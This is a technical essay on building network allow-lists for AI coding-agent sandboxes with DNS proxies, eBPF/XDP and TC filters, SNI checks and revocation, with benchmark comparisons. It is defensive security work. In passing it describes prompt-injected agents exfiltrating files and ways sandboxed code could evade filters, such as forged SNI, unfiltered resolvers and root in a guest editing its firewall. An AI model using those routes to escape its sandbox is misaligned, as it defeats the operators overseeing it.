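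GitHub uses a block-list, which permits everything not named on it. That works when the scripts aren't malicious and the troublesome domains are known. It would do little against exfiltration, since an attacker can register a new domain that isn't on any list. lawrencegripper's open-source project, which produces logs in the same format, also supports allow-lists. Its proxy adds the addresses of permitted names to a kernel list, and a packet check blocks programs that bypass the proxy. It doesn't support IPv6, so it removes IPv6 addresses from DNS answers and blocks IPv6 connections. This is sensible, because if the filter checked only IPv4, programs could still connect to any address over IPv6.

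Another small project, Netfence, is intended mainly for agents. Its developer, dangoodmanUT, wrote in a January 2026 *Show HN* post that a local service resolves the permitted names and sends their addresses to an eBPF filter. The developer claims there is no network performance penalty but gives no measurements.

Cilium applies the method across whole clusters, which makes its rules slightly looser. According to Cilium, it collects addresses from the DNS answers to every pod on a machine, and any pod with a matching rule can use them. One agent's lookup can therefore open an address for another agent that has permission for the same name. If several agents share a host, giving each agent its own map would prevent this.

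Cilium's behaviour during a failure is closer to what a security filter needs. Cilium's *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)* describes an experimental proxy that keeps answering DNS queries while the main Cilium process is down. Pods can still reach names that Cilium had already processed, but Cilium drops traffic to newly resolved names because it cannot assign them an identity.

### Aliases and wildcards

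An approved name often leads to another name before it leads to an address. For example, a developer might approve only docs.example.com, which is an alias (a DNS CNAME record) for a name that belongs to a hosting company. The proxy should check the name the program asked for against the list, then follow the alias and accept the addresses at the end. Callendrello and Wicki's design does this by recording each address under the name in the original query. If the list had to include every intermediate name, developers would be approving hosting companies they had never heard of, and each approval could cover much more than the documentation site.

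The expiry should follow the shortest TTL in the chain. Otherwise the filter might keep an address after the alias had moved elsewhere.

Following aliases lets whoever controls the approved domain choose the addresses. That person could point the name at a server inside the operator's network, which the agent should not reach. The proxy can prevent this by discarding answers that contain private or local addresses, unless the operator has permitted them. A stranger may also be able to take over the hosting account that a forgotten alias points to. The proxy can't detect that from the answer, so the best protection is to keep the allow-list short and remove names that nobody needs.

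Which names a wildcard matches depends on its exact form. In Cilium, the pattern *.cilium.io matches sub.cilium.io but not cilium.io itself or names two levels below it. A double asterisk matches names at every level below the domain, and a single asterisk on its own matches all names. The same pattern may match different names in other products, so an approval prompt should state which names the pattern would permit.

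A proxy can enforce a wildcard only as names appear in queries, because nobody can list every matching name in advance. The proxy also has to forward queries with any text in place of the asterisk, so an operator who cannot avoid a wildcard needs another control that examines the queries.

### Expired addresses and open connections

In the timeline, the download that began at 26 seconds might still be running at 85 seconds, when its address expires. A filter that checks every packet against the map would then cut off the download before it finished.

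Cilium avoids this by keeping an address until its TTL has expired and no connection is using it, as Callendrello and Wicki describe. By default it keeps up to 50 addresses per name for each pod. Beyond that, it discards the oldest first, except those a live connection is using. It therefore always has room for the address the program has just received, unlike a firewall that keeps the first 100 and ignores later ones.

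In the open-source filter g0efilter, address entries expire with the TTL, but Linux's connection tracking lets established connections continue. New connections to an expired address fail until the program looks up the name again. Cilium's design keeps the whole address permitted, so one long download can also keep it open to new connections. g0efilter's approach is better for an agent, and an XDP filter could copy it by adding a second map that lists established connections.

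Strict expiry can break ordinary software. Some programs keep an address in memory long after its TTL expires, and very short TTLs leave little time even for programs that respect them. Callendrello and Wicki give the TTL for S3, Amazon's storage service, as five seconds. If a program looked up S3 and then spent six seconds preparing a file, the filter would block its connection to that address.

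Keeping an address in the map a little longer than its TTL solves most of this. For example, the proxy could return a TTL of 60 seconds to the program but keep the address in the map for 90. A long margin is riskier, since a cloud provider may give the address to another customer before the entry expires. Cilium at one time kept DNS data for at least an hour by default, which would be a long time for a security filter.

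Programs can also cache DNS answers from before the filter started or its policy changed. g0efilter clears its resolved addresses whenever it reloads its policy and adds them again as new lookups arrive. A program that relies on a cached answer loses access until a new lookup restores the address. This is inconvenient but safe, because it blocks approved traffic rather than letting unapproved traffic through. Starting the proxy and filter before the agent avoids the problem at launch.

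When a developer revokes an approval, the filter should ignore the TTL and remove the name's addresses at once. It can do so safely only if it has recorded which names resolved to each address. Callendrello and Wicki give the example of ebpf.com and cilium.io sharing one address. If an operator removes the rule for cilium.io, the address stays open because ebpf.com is still allowed. An address filter cannot distinguish the two sites, so the agent can still reach cilium.io.

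### Many domains behind one address

Domains on the web normally share an IP address with other domains. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that only 0.2% of the .com, .net and .org domains they examined had an IPv4 address to themselves in February 2025. Four addresses belonging to the website builder Squarespace each served about 9.7 million live domains. The counts leave out subdomains, so they understate the sharing.

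The 0.2% figure includes many obscure and unused sites that no coding agent will visit. Among the million most popular domains, 9% had an address that no other domain in that group used, and among the top 100 the share was 19%. So even the sites that agents are most likely to need usually share an address with other domains.

Some providers have loosened the link between names and addresses further. *The Ties that un-Bind* (Fayed, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Cloudflare, a large CDN, that picks an address at random for each DNS query. Cloudflare ran it on live traffic for more than 20 million host names, first with a pool of about 4,000 addresses, then with 256 and finally with one. Given enough time, every host name appears on every address in the pool, so an address identifies the provider but not the site the client wants.

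When an approved name resolves to addresses from a large pool, a busy agent keeps adding new ones to the filter's map, and each also leads to millions of other sites. If all 20 million host names share one address, the map never needs to change, but approving one name opens all of them.

Habib and colleagues mention a 2022 case in which Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block several websites by address. The addresses were shared Cloudflare addresses, so people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated sites. An allow-list that uses shared addresses has the opposite problem of permitting too much. This is worse for exfiltration, because anyone can open an account with a large hosting company and may end up on the same address as an approved site.

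### Checking the host name in the TLS handshake

A filter can tell apart sites that share an address by reading the host name in the SNI field of the TLS handshake. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, does this in Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted or AI-written code. The firewall reads the first unencrypted bytes of the handshake and rejects the connection if the host name is not on the list. The operator can change the list while the sandbox is running. Vercel chose this over a web proxy because a proxy would break other protocols, such as those used by the Redis and Postgres databases. The firewall falls back to address rules for traffic without TLS.

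The check works well when an agent has been misled. If an injected instruction sends the .env file to a site that shares an address with docs.example.com, an ordinary tool such as curl puts the real destination in the SNI field, and the filter can reject the connection before the file leaves. The rule can also require every TLS connection to include the field. Fayed and colleagues cite a finding that over 99% of TLS connections to major CDNs included it in 2017, so this requirement should break few connections.

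Vercel's claim that compromised code "cannot exfiltrate data" is too strong, partly because the code can still send data to a permitted host. The SNI field also doesn't prove who runs the server or which site will receive the request. Hostile code can put an approved name in the field while connecting to some other server, and a filter that checked only SNI would accept the connection.

Checking the address as well closes most of that gap. The filter can require that the stated name is approved and that the destination address came from a recent lookup of that name. Alternatively, a proxy can ignore the client's chosen address, look up the stated name itself and connect there, so that a false name leads only to the approved site. Hostile code can still connect to the approved site's provider and name that site in the handshake, then ask for a different site inside the encrypted request. Some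 providers reject such a mismatch. Where they don't, only a control that terminates TLS can detect it.

An SNI check is harder to build into a packet filter than an address check. The host name arrives only after the TCP connection has opened, and the first TLS message may span several packets, especially now that newer encryption keys have made it longer. A filter that judges each packet separately could miss part of the name. In practice, the kernel filter can check addresses and pass new TLS connections to a user-space proxy that assembles the message. QUIC needs separate handling because it adds another layer of encryption to its handshake. Blocking QUIC is simple, and most web clients then fall back to TCP.

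Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the real host name from filters that check the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. The standard is new, but Chrome and Firefox have supported it since 2023, and Cloudflare offers it for sites on its network. The command-line tools and programming libraries that agents mostly use have adopted it more slowly, so SNI checks still work for much of their traffic. That will probably change as more libraries add support for ECH.

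Clients usually get the key for ECH from a DNS record, so an operator who runs the DNS proxy can leave the key out of the answer. Ordinary clients then send the host name in readable form. Hostile code could bring its own copy of the key, and the filter would then see only the provider's public name in the outer message. If nobody has approved that public name, an allow-list rejects the connection, whereas a block-list would let it through.

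## How an XDP program filters an agent's outgoing packets

An XDP program runs when a network interface receives a packet, but an agent exfiltrates data in the packets it sends. In July 2021, a developer attached an XDP program to a container's interface and found that it detected only incoming packets, although the capture tool tcpdump recorded both directions. Høiland-Jørgensen (2021), in *Using XDP in docker swarm to track outgoing traffic*, replied that XDP works only on incoming traffic and suggested using the TC hook or attaching the program to the other end of the container's veth pair, outside the container.

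The design below relies on the veth option, which works because a packet that leaves the container also arrives at the host. Engineers already use the design's parts separately, but no known published system combines them for agents.

### From the container to the host

A container usually has its own network namespace, a private set of interfaces, addresses and routes. One end of the veth pair, often named eth0, is in that namespace, and the other end is on the host. The driver's source code, Emelianov's *drivers/net/veth.c*, shows what happens to an outgoing packet:

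1. The container's network stack builds the packet and hands it to eth0.
2. The driver places the packet in a queue that belongs to the host end and has room for 256 packets.
3. The kernel takes packets from the queue and runs the host end's XDP program once for each.
4. The driver acts on the program's return value, for example by passing the packet to the host's network stack or by freeing its memory.

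Packets going into the container don't trigger this program, because the host end sends them instead of receiving them. Replies therefore reach the agent without a lookup.

Cilium's *Program Types* describes five verdicts. XDP_PASS sends the packet on to the network stack, and XDP_DROP discards it. XDP_ABORTED also discards it but reports an error. XDP_TX sends the packet back out of the interface it arrived on, and XDP_REDIRECT sends it elsewhere, such as to another interface. An allow-list needs only XDP_PASS and XDP_DROP. Many programming mistakes fail closed, because XDP_ABORTED has the value zero and the veth driver also drops packets when it doesn't recognise the return value. A packet that passes must still get through the host's routing and ordinary firewall rules.

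If the program silently drops a packet, the client keeps waiting for a reply. The program could instead use XDP_TX to answer an opening TCP packet with a reset, so that the agent's command fails immediately. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *Veth pair swallow packets for XDP_TX operation*, the container's end of the veth pair would then need an XDP program too, though one that passes every packet is enough. Sending resets is probably not worth the trouble, since the DNS proxy already refuses most unapproved destinations before the client has an address to connect to.

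On a machine with the usual 4,096-byte memory pages, the driver accepts a program only if the maximum packet size at the container's end is about 3,500 bytes or less, unless the program supports packets spread over several pages. Ordinary Ethernet packets of 1,500 bytes fit, but the 9,000-byte packets that some data centres use don't. The driver also turns off segmentation offload at the container's end, so the container can no longer hand over TCP data in large blocks to be split later. It sends more and smaller packets instead, and it cannot turn the feature back on while the program is attached.

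### Virtual machines and netkit devices

A virtual machine usually reaches its host through a tap interface, a virtual network interface with a program at its other end. When the guest sends a packet, the hypervisor writes it to the tap interface, and the host's kernel receives it there. An XDP program on the tap interface can therefore filter the guest's outgoing packets. In *tap*, Wang (2017) added XDP support for tap interfaces to Linux 4.14.

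*Accelerating VM Networking through XDP* (Wang, 2017) presents a design for a virtual-machine switch with much the same structure as this filter. A user-space process fills eBPF maps, and an XDP program on each interface looks up every packet's destination. The switch was unfinished at the time, and it looked up hardware addresses instead of IP addresses. It also passed packets with unknown destinations to the normal kernel path, whereas an allow-list would drop them.

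Some sandbox services also put a veth pair behind the virtual machine. According to Tensorlake's *updating egress policies on running sandboxes*, all of a sandbox's outgoing traffic crosses a known veth interface, whether the sandbox uses Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, or gVisor, which isolates containers from the host's kernel. An operator running both kinds of sandbox could use one filter for all of them.

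Netkit devices, which replace veth pairs in some Kubernetes clusters, don't accept native XDP programs. In *netkit*, a change merged in April 2026, Borkmann added support for AF_XDP, a type of socket that exchanges raw packets with user-space programs, but the same code returns "not supported" when a user tries to load an XDP program. Generic XDP may still work because it doesn't need driver support. However, according to the kernel's configuration entry *config netkit*, netkit has its own eBPF hook in the device's transmission routine, so a cluster that uses netkit should probably run the allow-list there.

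### The program

The filter reads the headers from the outside in and drops anything it cannot interpret. In simplified form, for IPv4 only, it looks like this:

```
filter(packet, interface):
    if packet.length < 14:               return XDP_DROP  # Ethernet header
    if ethernet.type == ARP:             return check_arp(packet)
    if ethernet.type != IPv4:            return XDP_DROP

    if packet.length < 14 + 20:          return XDP_DROP  # shortest IPv4 header
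    if ip.header_length < 20:            return XDP_DROP
    if ip.is_fragment:                   return XDP_DROP
    if ip.protocol not in (TCP, UDP):    return XDP_DROP

    ports = 14 + ip.header_length
    if packet.length < ports + 4:        return XDP_DROP  # both port numbers

    key  = (interface, ip.protocol, ip.destination, destination_port)
    rule = allowed.lookup(key)
    if rule is missing:                  return XDP_DROP
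    if rule.expires <= now:              return XDP_DROP
    return XDP_PASS
```

The program has to read the IP header's length from the packet, because optional fields can make an IPv4 header longer than 20 bytes. If it always assumed 20 bytes, it could mistake part of an optional field for the port number.

In the earlier timeline, the DNS proxy resolves docs.example.com to 198.51.100.10 and permits that address until the 85-second mark. When the agent connects at 26 seconds, the XDP program finds an entry for that address and TCP port 443, so it passes the packet. It drops a packet to collect.example.net at 203.0.113.80 because it finds no matching entry.

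The program also checks packet length because the verifier rejects any program that might read past the end of a packet. iximiuz Labs' *Hands-On with XDP* calls satisfying the verifier one of the hardest parts of XDP development. The verifier also requires loops to end, limits local variables to 512 bytes and rejects a program if checking all its paths means examining more than a million instructions. An address filter is far below those limits, but a program that parsed web requests might exceed them.

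### The map's key and value

The map needs one entry for each destination that a sandbox may reach:

| Part | Field | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Interface number | 4 bytes | 7 |
| Key | Destination address | 4 bytes | 198.51.100.10 |
| Key | Destination port | 2 bytes | 443 |
| Key | Protocol | 1 byte | TCP |
| Value | Expiry time | 8 bytes | 85 seconds |
| Value | Domain number | 4 bytes | 12, for docs.example.com |

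The interface number gives each sandbox its own list, even when several sandboxes share one map. The kernel supplies this number, so code in the sandbox cannot forge it. A source address identifies the sandbox less reliably, because a process with root in the container may be able to write any source address into its packets.

The domain number shows in the logs which approval a packet used, and helps the approval service find the entries to delete when a developer revokes a domain. It has no effect on the verdict.

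The kernel program and the DNS proxy must use the same clock for expiry times. Linux offers eBPF programs one clock that stops while the machine is suspended and another that keeps running. The clock that keeps running is safer for a developer's laptop, because with the other, an approval could still be valid after the laptop had been suspended overnight.

An exact-match map finds an entry only when the whole key matches. A longest-prefix-match map, the kind CargoWall uses, can also match a range of addresses such as 198.51.100.0/24, which covers the 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits.

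Suppose the exact-match table contains 198.51.100.10, which expires at 85 seconds, and 198.51.100.24, which expires at 110. The prefix map contains the same expiring entry for 198.51.100.10 and a permanent entry for 198.51.100.0/24. At 90 seconds, the agent sends four packets to port 443:

| Destination | Exact-match table | Prefix map |
|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.10 | Drop, entry expired | Drop, most specific entry expired |
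| 198.51.100.24 | Pass | Pass, within the range |
| 198.51.100.77 | Drop, no entry | Pass, within the range |
| 203.0.113.80 | Drop, no entry | Drop, no entry |

The prefix map allows packets to 198.51.100.77, an address that no DNS lookup returned. Allowing the whole range is useful if one trusted service owns it, but dangerous if a hosting company does.

The program drops the packet to 198.51.100.10 even though the range permits that address permanently, because the lookup returns only the most specific entry, which has expired. An operator who needs ranges can avoid this by keeping them in a separate map, which the program checks only if it finds no valid entry in the exact-match table.

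Prefix maps also complicate port rules slightly, because the key has to put the interface number, protocol and port before the address so that matching an address range still requires matching all three. A rule for TCP port 443 and a /24 range has a prefix of 32 + 8 + 16 + 24 = 80 bits. For addresses that come from DNS answers, the exact-match table is simpler and allows fewer addresses.

### Native and generic mode

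In native mode, the network driver runs the XDP program before the kernel allocates a socket buffer, the structure that holds a packet's metadata. In generic mode, the kernel runs the program after allocating the buffer. Cilium describes generic mode as mainly for developers testing programs. For production, it recommends native mode or offloaded mode, in which the network card runs the program. Native and generic mode enforce the same rules, so they differ mostly in speed.

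Native mode loses most of its advantage for a container's outgoing packets, because the container's network stack has already built a socket buffer by the time a packet reaches the veth pair. In *veth*, the change that added native XDP to the driver, Makita acknowledges that it is "generally doing the same thing as generic XDP" and presents it as a starting point for other features.

The veth driver may have to copy a packet before running the XDP program, for example if the packet shares memory with another copy or has too little free space in front. Most TCP data probably needs this copy, because the sender keeps the original in case it has to resend it. If the copy fails, the driver drops the packet.

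For virtual machines, Wang's tap code runs the XDP program on small packets before it builds a socket buffer, and uses generic mode for large ones. A packet filter therefore benefits more from native mode at a tap interface than at a veth pair.

The software that loads an XDP program can specify a mode. An operator who depends on native mode should specify it, so that loading fails if the driver doesn't support it. Otherwise the kernel may choose generic mode without anyone noticing.

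### What the program cannot read

The kernel gives an XDP program the start and end of the packet's data and the numbers of the interface and queue that received it, but nothing about the process that sent it. So an operator who wants to let pip reach a site but block curl from it has to run the two in separate sandboxes or add a hook in the kernel's socket code.

Most packets contain no domain name, so the filter relies on the DNS proxy to record the right addresses. If the proxy wrote a wrong address to the map, the program would still filter packets by that address.

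Encryption hides most web content from the XDP program. Even without encryption, the program can read only one packet at a time, so it cannot reliably interpret a web request that spans several, according to iximiuz Labs.

### Cutting off a connection that is already open

Suppose a developer approves docs.example.com, then notices that the agent is uploading a large archive there. Once the approval service deletes the site's address from the map, the program drops any further packets to it, including those already waiting in the veth queue, because it looks up the address when a packet leaves the queue. Only the part of the archive that had already passed this check leaves the machine.

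A control that checks only when a connection opens does not block traffic on connections that are already open. For example, agent-sandbox's *network filter* can send an agent's traffic to a proxy on the host, which checks each new connection against its block-list. If the operator later blocks a domain, an open connection to it normally continues unless the proxy closes it, as OpenShell does when its rules change.

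The agent's command doesn't fail immediately, because TCP treats the missing packets as a network fault and resends them. On Linux, this continues for around 15 minutes by default, unless the command has its own time limit. The system should tell the agent that the developer has revoked access. Otherwise, the agent may spend that time trying to repair the connection.

Revocation also blocks only outgoing packets. The server's packets can still reach the container until the server stops sending because it receives no acknowledgements. This is acceptable if the aim is to stop data leaving. If the developer revoked the domain because its pages contain injected instructions, the system should also block incoming packets or close the connection inside the sandbox.

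A legitimate download would also stall when its address expired, unless the filter had the second map suggested earlier, which lists established connections.

That remedy has two consequences for revocation:

- The approval service has to delete matching entries from both maps. It should delete the address first, because otherwise a new connection could open between the two deletions.
- The program must always check an opening TCP packet against the address map. If it accepted the packet because of an old connection entry, a client that reused the same port could open a new connection to an expired address.

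### Traffic that a default-deny filter has to handle

The program drops any traffic that doesn't match a rule, so most gaps in the rules break software rather than cause leaks. Some types of traffic still need a deliberate decision.

The simplified program drops all IPv6 packets. This is safe, but an agent could lose access to services that have only IPv6 addresses. To support IPv6, the program needs a second map with 16-byte addresses and must allow the ICMPv6 messages used to find neighbouring machines. IPv6 packets can also have extra headers before the TCP or UDP header. The verifier requires loops to end, so the program can read only a limited number of these headers and should drop packets with more. Dropping every packet with extra headers would be simpler and would rarely affect ordinary web traffic.

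**UDP and QUIC.** The protocol is part of the key, so an approval for TCP port 443 doesn't open UDP port 443, which QUIC normally uses. If UDP port 443 stays closed, most web clients use TCP instead. If the operator permits QUIC, the address rule works the same way, since QUIC packets have ordinary IP and UDP headers.

When IP splits a packet into fragments, only the first contains the port numbers. The program cannot check the others without storing information from the first, so it should drop them all. Little web traffic depends on fragments, because TCP normally adjusts its packet size to avoid them and the QUIC standard forbids them, as Föger and Kempf note in *Accelerating QUIC with XDP*.

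Before a container can send an IPv4 packet, it uses the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) to find its gateway's hardware address. The program should permit requests for the gateway's address and replies that give the container's own address, and drop other ARP messages. Dropping them matters most if the host end connects to a bridge, which can forward them to other containers. The sandbox's manager could instead set the hardware addresses of the container and gateway in advance and block ARP entirely.

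The sandbox needs a permanent rule allowing traffic to the DNS proxy's address on port 53, for both UDP and TCP. The sandbox's settings should list the proxy as its DNS resolver, because XDP runs before the host's ordinary firewall. If a program sends a query to another resolver, the XDP filter drops it before the firewall can redirect it to the proxy. By default, OpenSandbox, which combines a DNS proxy with Linux's nftables firewall, permits up to three name servers from the sandbox's settings. A proxy on the host can contact those servers itself, so the sandbox needs no rule for them.

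Some DNS lookups don't cross the veth pair. *proxy agents* (2026), an account of building an agent sandbox, notes that Docker provides a resolver at the loopback address 127.0.0.11 even on a network with no route to the internet. A query to that address stays inside the container's namespace, so an XDP program on the host cannot check it. If Docker then forwards the query from the host, the name leaves the machine without passing the filter. The operator should either have this resolver forward queries to the DNS proxy or disable its forwarding.

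An XDP program filters only the interface it is attached to. A container that joins a second Docker network gets another veth pair, and traffic can leave through that pair unfiltered. The software that creates the sandbox should attach the filter to every new interface and refuse to start the agent if any attachment fails.

AF_XDP sockets can send packets directly to a network driver. Föger and Kempf warn that programs using them bypass the system's ordinary firewall. Borkmann's netkit change lets a container use these sockets with a queue on the physical network card, mainly for virtual machines. An agent's sandbox should not have such a queue unless another control covers it.

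Agents can also communicate without any network interface. In agent-sandbox's proxy mode, the sandbox reaches the host's proxy through Unix sockets, which pass data between processes on the same machine. Those messages never become packets on a veth pair, and the proxy sends its own traffic from the host, so the proxy has to enforce the domain list.

The program checks packets that cross the veth pair before the host delivers them, so default deny applies to traffic bound for the host's own services or another container as well as the internet. It also blocks the metadata address from which many cloud machines obtain credentials, with no special rule.

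### Keeping the filter out of the sandbox's control

A process with root in the container can usually manage interfaces in its own network namespace if the container has network administration rights, so it could remove a filter from eth0. It can't manage the host end of the veth pair. If it deletes eth0, Linux removes both ends and the container loses its connection.

This protection depends on the container being isolated from the host. A container that shares the host's network has no veth pair to filter, and one with broad host privileges might be able to detach the program or edit its map.

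ccvm's *Egress control* shows the weaker arrangement. ccvm runs Claude Code in a virtual machine and installs the firewall inside the guest, using a system service that runs as root. This can restrain an agent that runs as an ordinary user, but code that gains root in the guest could change the rules. isorun's *network filtering* describes the stronger arrangement, with rules on the host's side of each virtual machine's tap interface. Code inside the guest cannot disable those rules by changing its own firewall.

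The host's software can still remove the protection by accident, because the veth driver passes every packet when no XDP program is attached. The sandbox's manager should attach the program before switching on the host end of the veth pair. The driver supports this order, so the agent never has an unfiltered connection.

The same problem can occur later if the loader crashes. Modern loaders often attach an XDP program through a link object, and the kernel detaches the program when the last process holding that object exits. The loader can prevent this by pinning the link in the BPF file system, so that the link remains after the process exits. Updates are less risky because Linux can replace one XDP program with another without a gap in filtering.

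As a further safeguard, an operator can have the host drop packets that have not passed the filter. The XDP program adds a few bytes of metadata in front of each packet it approves, and a TC program on the host drops any packet without that metadata. If the XDP program is missing, the sandbox then loses network access instead of gaining unrestricted access. This adds a second check for every packet.

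### The closest existing systems

isorun's filter is close to this design in its placement. It checks every packet from a virtual machine on the host, and it reads DNS answers to keep its list of addresses current. However, iptables sends each packet to a user-space program for a decision, while an XDP program would decide in the kernel.

OpenSandbox also uses a DNS proxy and expiring addresses, and it enforces its address rules with nftables. Operators can change its policy over HTTP while the sandbox is running. Tensorlake also allows policy changes on running sandboxes, and it enforces its policies at the host's boundary.

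Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* shows how an operator can change a sandbox's permissions in Kubernetes using Cilium's domain rules. At first, one sandbox can copy a repository from github.com and another cannot. The operator then adds a policy for the second sandbox, without a request from the agent, and its copy succeeds too.

Docker's agent sandboxes block direct TCP and UDP connections to outside services and send all traffic through an HTTP proxy on the host. An XDP filter in this setup would need a rule for the proxy but none for individual websites, because the proxy would decide which domains the agent could reach.

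## What enforcement costs, and how XDP compares with other places to filter

Packet filtering adds so little overhead for most agents that a faster filter would save them almost nothing. XDP is fast in the right conditions, but its speed is a reason to use it for a domain allow-list only if filtering overhead is large enough to matter, XDP reduces that overhead, and the reduction holds when the packets come from a container on the same machine.

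### What a packet check costs an agent

*The eXpress Data Path* (Høiland-Jørgensen, Brouer and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of an XDP program that only counted packets and passed them to the network stack. The program reduced the rate that one processor core could handle from 4.8 to 4.5 million packets a second, and the paper puts the extra work at 13.3 nanoseconds per packet. At that rate, a coding agent uploading a 10 MB archive to an approved host, which takes about 7,000 packets of the usual 1,500 bytes, would add about 0.09 milliseconds of work.

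An allow-list program would take longer per packet, because it also looks up the destination and checks the clock. *Performance Implications of Packet Filtering with Linux eBPF* (Scholz, Raumer and colleagues, 2018) tested an XDP filter that checked addresses and ports against block lists. One core handled up to 7.2 million packets a second, or 139 nanoseconds per packet including the network driver's own work. At that rate, filtering the archive's packets would take about 1 millisecond. Sending the archive over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 0.8 seconds, so the developer would not notice the extra millisecond.

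Both teams tested incoming packets on physical network cards, so their results indicate only the likely scale of the overhead on a veth pair. The newer *Kernel-Level Per-Slice UPF Latency Measurement in Containerised 5G Core Networks* (2026) estimates overhead on a similar scale at the TC hook, with less than 90 nanoseconds per packet for a program that reads the clock and writes a log entry.

A long allow-list does not have to slow the filter down. *Performance Benchmark Analysis of Egress Filtering on Linux* (Vásquez Bernal, Crequy and Pochi, 2020) tested outgoing filters with between 10 and 1 million blocked address ranges, on servers with 10 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) links. TCP traffic ran at the full 10 Gbps, however long the list was, with both an eBPF program on the TC hook and IP sets, an older Linux facility for matching addresses. Ping times were about 27 microseconds with both,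 and most of that was probably the round trip itself.

The older iptables rules did worse because the kernel checks each packet against them one by one, but TCP throughput fell only above 10,000 rules, and processor use rose only above 1,000. An agent with 50 approved domains might need a few hundred addresses, which iptables could handle. Vásquez Bernal and colleagues left XDP out because it runs only on incoming packets, so they did not test the veth arrangement.

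Their tests also show roughly how long it takes to add an approved address. Every method loaded 100,000 address ranges in less than a second, or under 10 microseconds each on average. They warn that the time depends heavily on the test program, but a DNS proxy that writes one or two addresses before answering should still be fast enough.

The software around a filter can use more processor time than the filter itself. Kinvolk's *Egress Filtering Benchmark Part 2* repeated the work with Cilium and Calico, another networking system for Kubernetes. With 1,470-byte UDP packets, Calico carried 2.5 to 2.7 Gbps and Cilium about 2.3 Gbps. At 1 Gbps, Cilium used about 40% of the processor. Kinvolk found that much of that time went to iptables rules, probably because Cilium's default set-up still relied on an older Kubernetes component. The Cilium features involved were in beta, and Cilium has changed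 since 2020. But an operator who put an XDP filter in front of such a system would still have this overhead, because every packet that passed the filter would go through the same software.

### Where XDP's speed comes from

XDP's best-known results are for dropping packets. Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues dropped 24 million packets a second on one core with XDP, compared with 4.8 million with the fastest iptables set-up and 1.8 million with iptables and connection tracking. XDP is quicker because it discards a packet before the kernel allocates a socket buffer for it. This helps a server under a flood of unwanted traffic more than it helps an agent's filter, which passes nearly everything it receives and mostly drops attempts to open a connection.

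Scholz and colleagues put XDP's advantage over iptables and its successor, nftables, at about tenfold in their results and fourfold in their conclusion. XDP peaked at 7.2 million packets a second and the older tools at 1.5 million with few rules, a ratio of nearly five. The XDP program also sent accepted packets straight back out of the network card, so they avoided the network stack. The typical packet delay was about 50 microseconds, but a few packets took up to 900.

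These experiments used the smallest packets, which are the hardest case because most of the work is done once per packet. Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues found that half of one core was enough to process 100 Gbps of 1,500-byte packets. *XNET* (2026), which tested XDP operations at 100 Gbps, reports much lower throughput with 64-byte packets than with packets of 750 or 1,500 bytes. An agent uploading a file sends mostly full-size packets.

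### The benchmark for outgoing traffic

The strongest evidence for XDP on outgoing traffic comes from Loophole Labs, a software company that published *An eBPF Loophole: Using XDP for Egress Traffic* in November 2025. It ran containers on two cloud machines with 200 Gbps connections and sent 1,500-byte packets between them. With native XDP on the veth pair, the containers reached about 194 Gbps. That was 9.2 times as fast as TC and 12.4 times as fast as iptables, which implies about 21 Gbps for TC and 16 Gbps for iptables. Generic XDP was slower than TC.

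This is a vendor's test of its own technique, and an allow-list may gain less from it. Loophole Labs' program redirected packets past the host's network stack. The filter described earlier passes permitted packets through that stack, so the host would still do much of the processing that Loophole Labs' program avoided.

Loophole Labs argued that TC is slow because the kernel has already routed and firewalled a packet by the time it reaches that hook. In the Hacker News discussion *An eBPF Loophole*, one reader asked whether this was also true of a packet reaching the veth pair. It is true of the container's own network stack, which has already built the packet and its socket buffer. Redirecting saves only the second pass, through the host's stack.

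A TC program can also run when a packet arrives at the host end of the veth pair, before the host routes it. Loophole Labs' explanation suggests that it tested TC at a later point. If so, part of the 9.2-fold difference comes from the packets' route more than from the choice of hook. The iptables result may also reflect the performance of nftables, because the post's author says the latest tests ran on Fedora 43, where the iptables command appears to use nftables underneath.

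Attaching an XDP program also disables segmentation offload on the veth pair, while a TC program leaves it on. A TC program can therefore check up to 64 KB of TCP data at once, which an XDP program would have to check as about 45 separate packets. According to the driver's source code, attaching XDP also turns on a feature at the host end that can merge packets again after they pass the filter. This should save some work in the host's network stack, but the filter still has to check each packet separately. For a large TCP upload, a TC filter could plausibly use less processor time than an XDP filter that passes packets, but no known published test compares the two.

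An operator could copy the redirection as well, but the program would then have to choose a route and rewrite the container's private address, which the host's stack normally does. The traffic would also bypass the host's ordinary firewall and its queues. prototype-kernel's *Disclaimer*, part of the XDP documentation, warns that XDP drops packets if the sending device is slower than the receiving one. A veth pair can easily deliver packets faster than a machine's internet connection can send them, so a large upload could lose many packets and have to resend them.

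Redirection also makes the filter depend on the network card's driver. *Line-Rate GTP-U Admission Control at the Edge of a Cloud-Native 5G Core* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes an XDP allow-list for mobile networks but has not yet measured it. It cites an engineer whose program, running on Amazon's cloud, silently fell back to generic mode and lost about a quarter of its packets. After the engineer fixed the fault, the bottleneck became Amazon's limit on packets per second, which a faster filter cannot raise.

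Generic XDP can be slower at capturing packets than libpcap, a much older library that runs in user space. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) found this on a virtual machine whose network card had no native XDP support. The test didn't cover filtering, but the finding is consistent with Loophole Labs' poor result for generic XDP.

### Other places to filter

Since speed rarely decides the matter, the choice depends more on what a control can identify and whether it can wait for an approval.

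| Control | When it acts | What identifies the sender | Can it wait for a person? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDP on the host's side | At each packet | The sandbox's interface | No | All traffic crossing the interface |
| TC hook in the same place | At each packet or block of TCP data | The sandbox's interface | No | All traffic crossing the interface |
| Cgroup connection hook | When a process opens a connection or sends UDP data | The process and its control group | Only by redirecting to a program that waits | Processes in the group |
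| Linux security module hook | Before a sensitive operation, such as connecting | The process, user and program | No | Every process on that kernel |
| Forced proxy | At each connection or web request | The sandbox's address | Yes, within the client's time limit | Web traffic, if packet rules block the rest |

For a container, the TC hook offers nearly everything that XDP does. It can use the same map, check every packet and cut off an open connection. It also keeps segmentation offload and works on an interface's outgoing side, so it can filter traffic from an agent that runs directly on the host. CargoWall uses TC, and most designs for containers should probably start with TC too.

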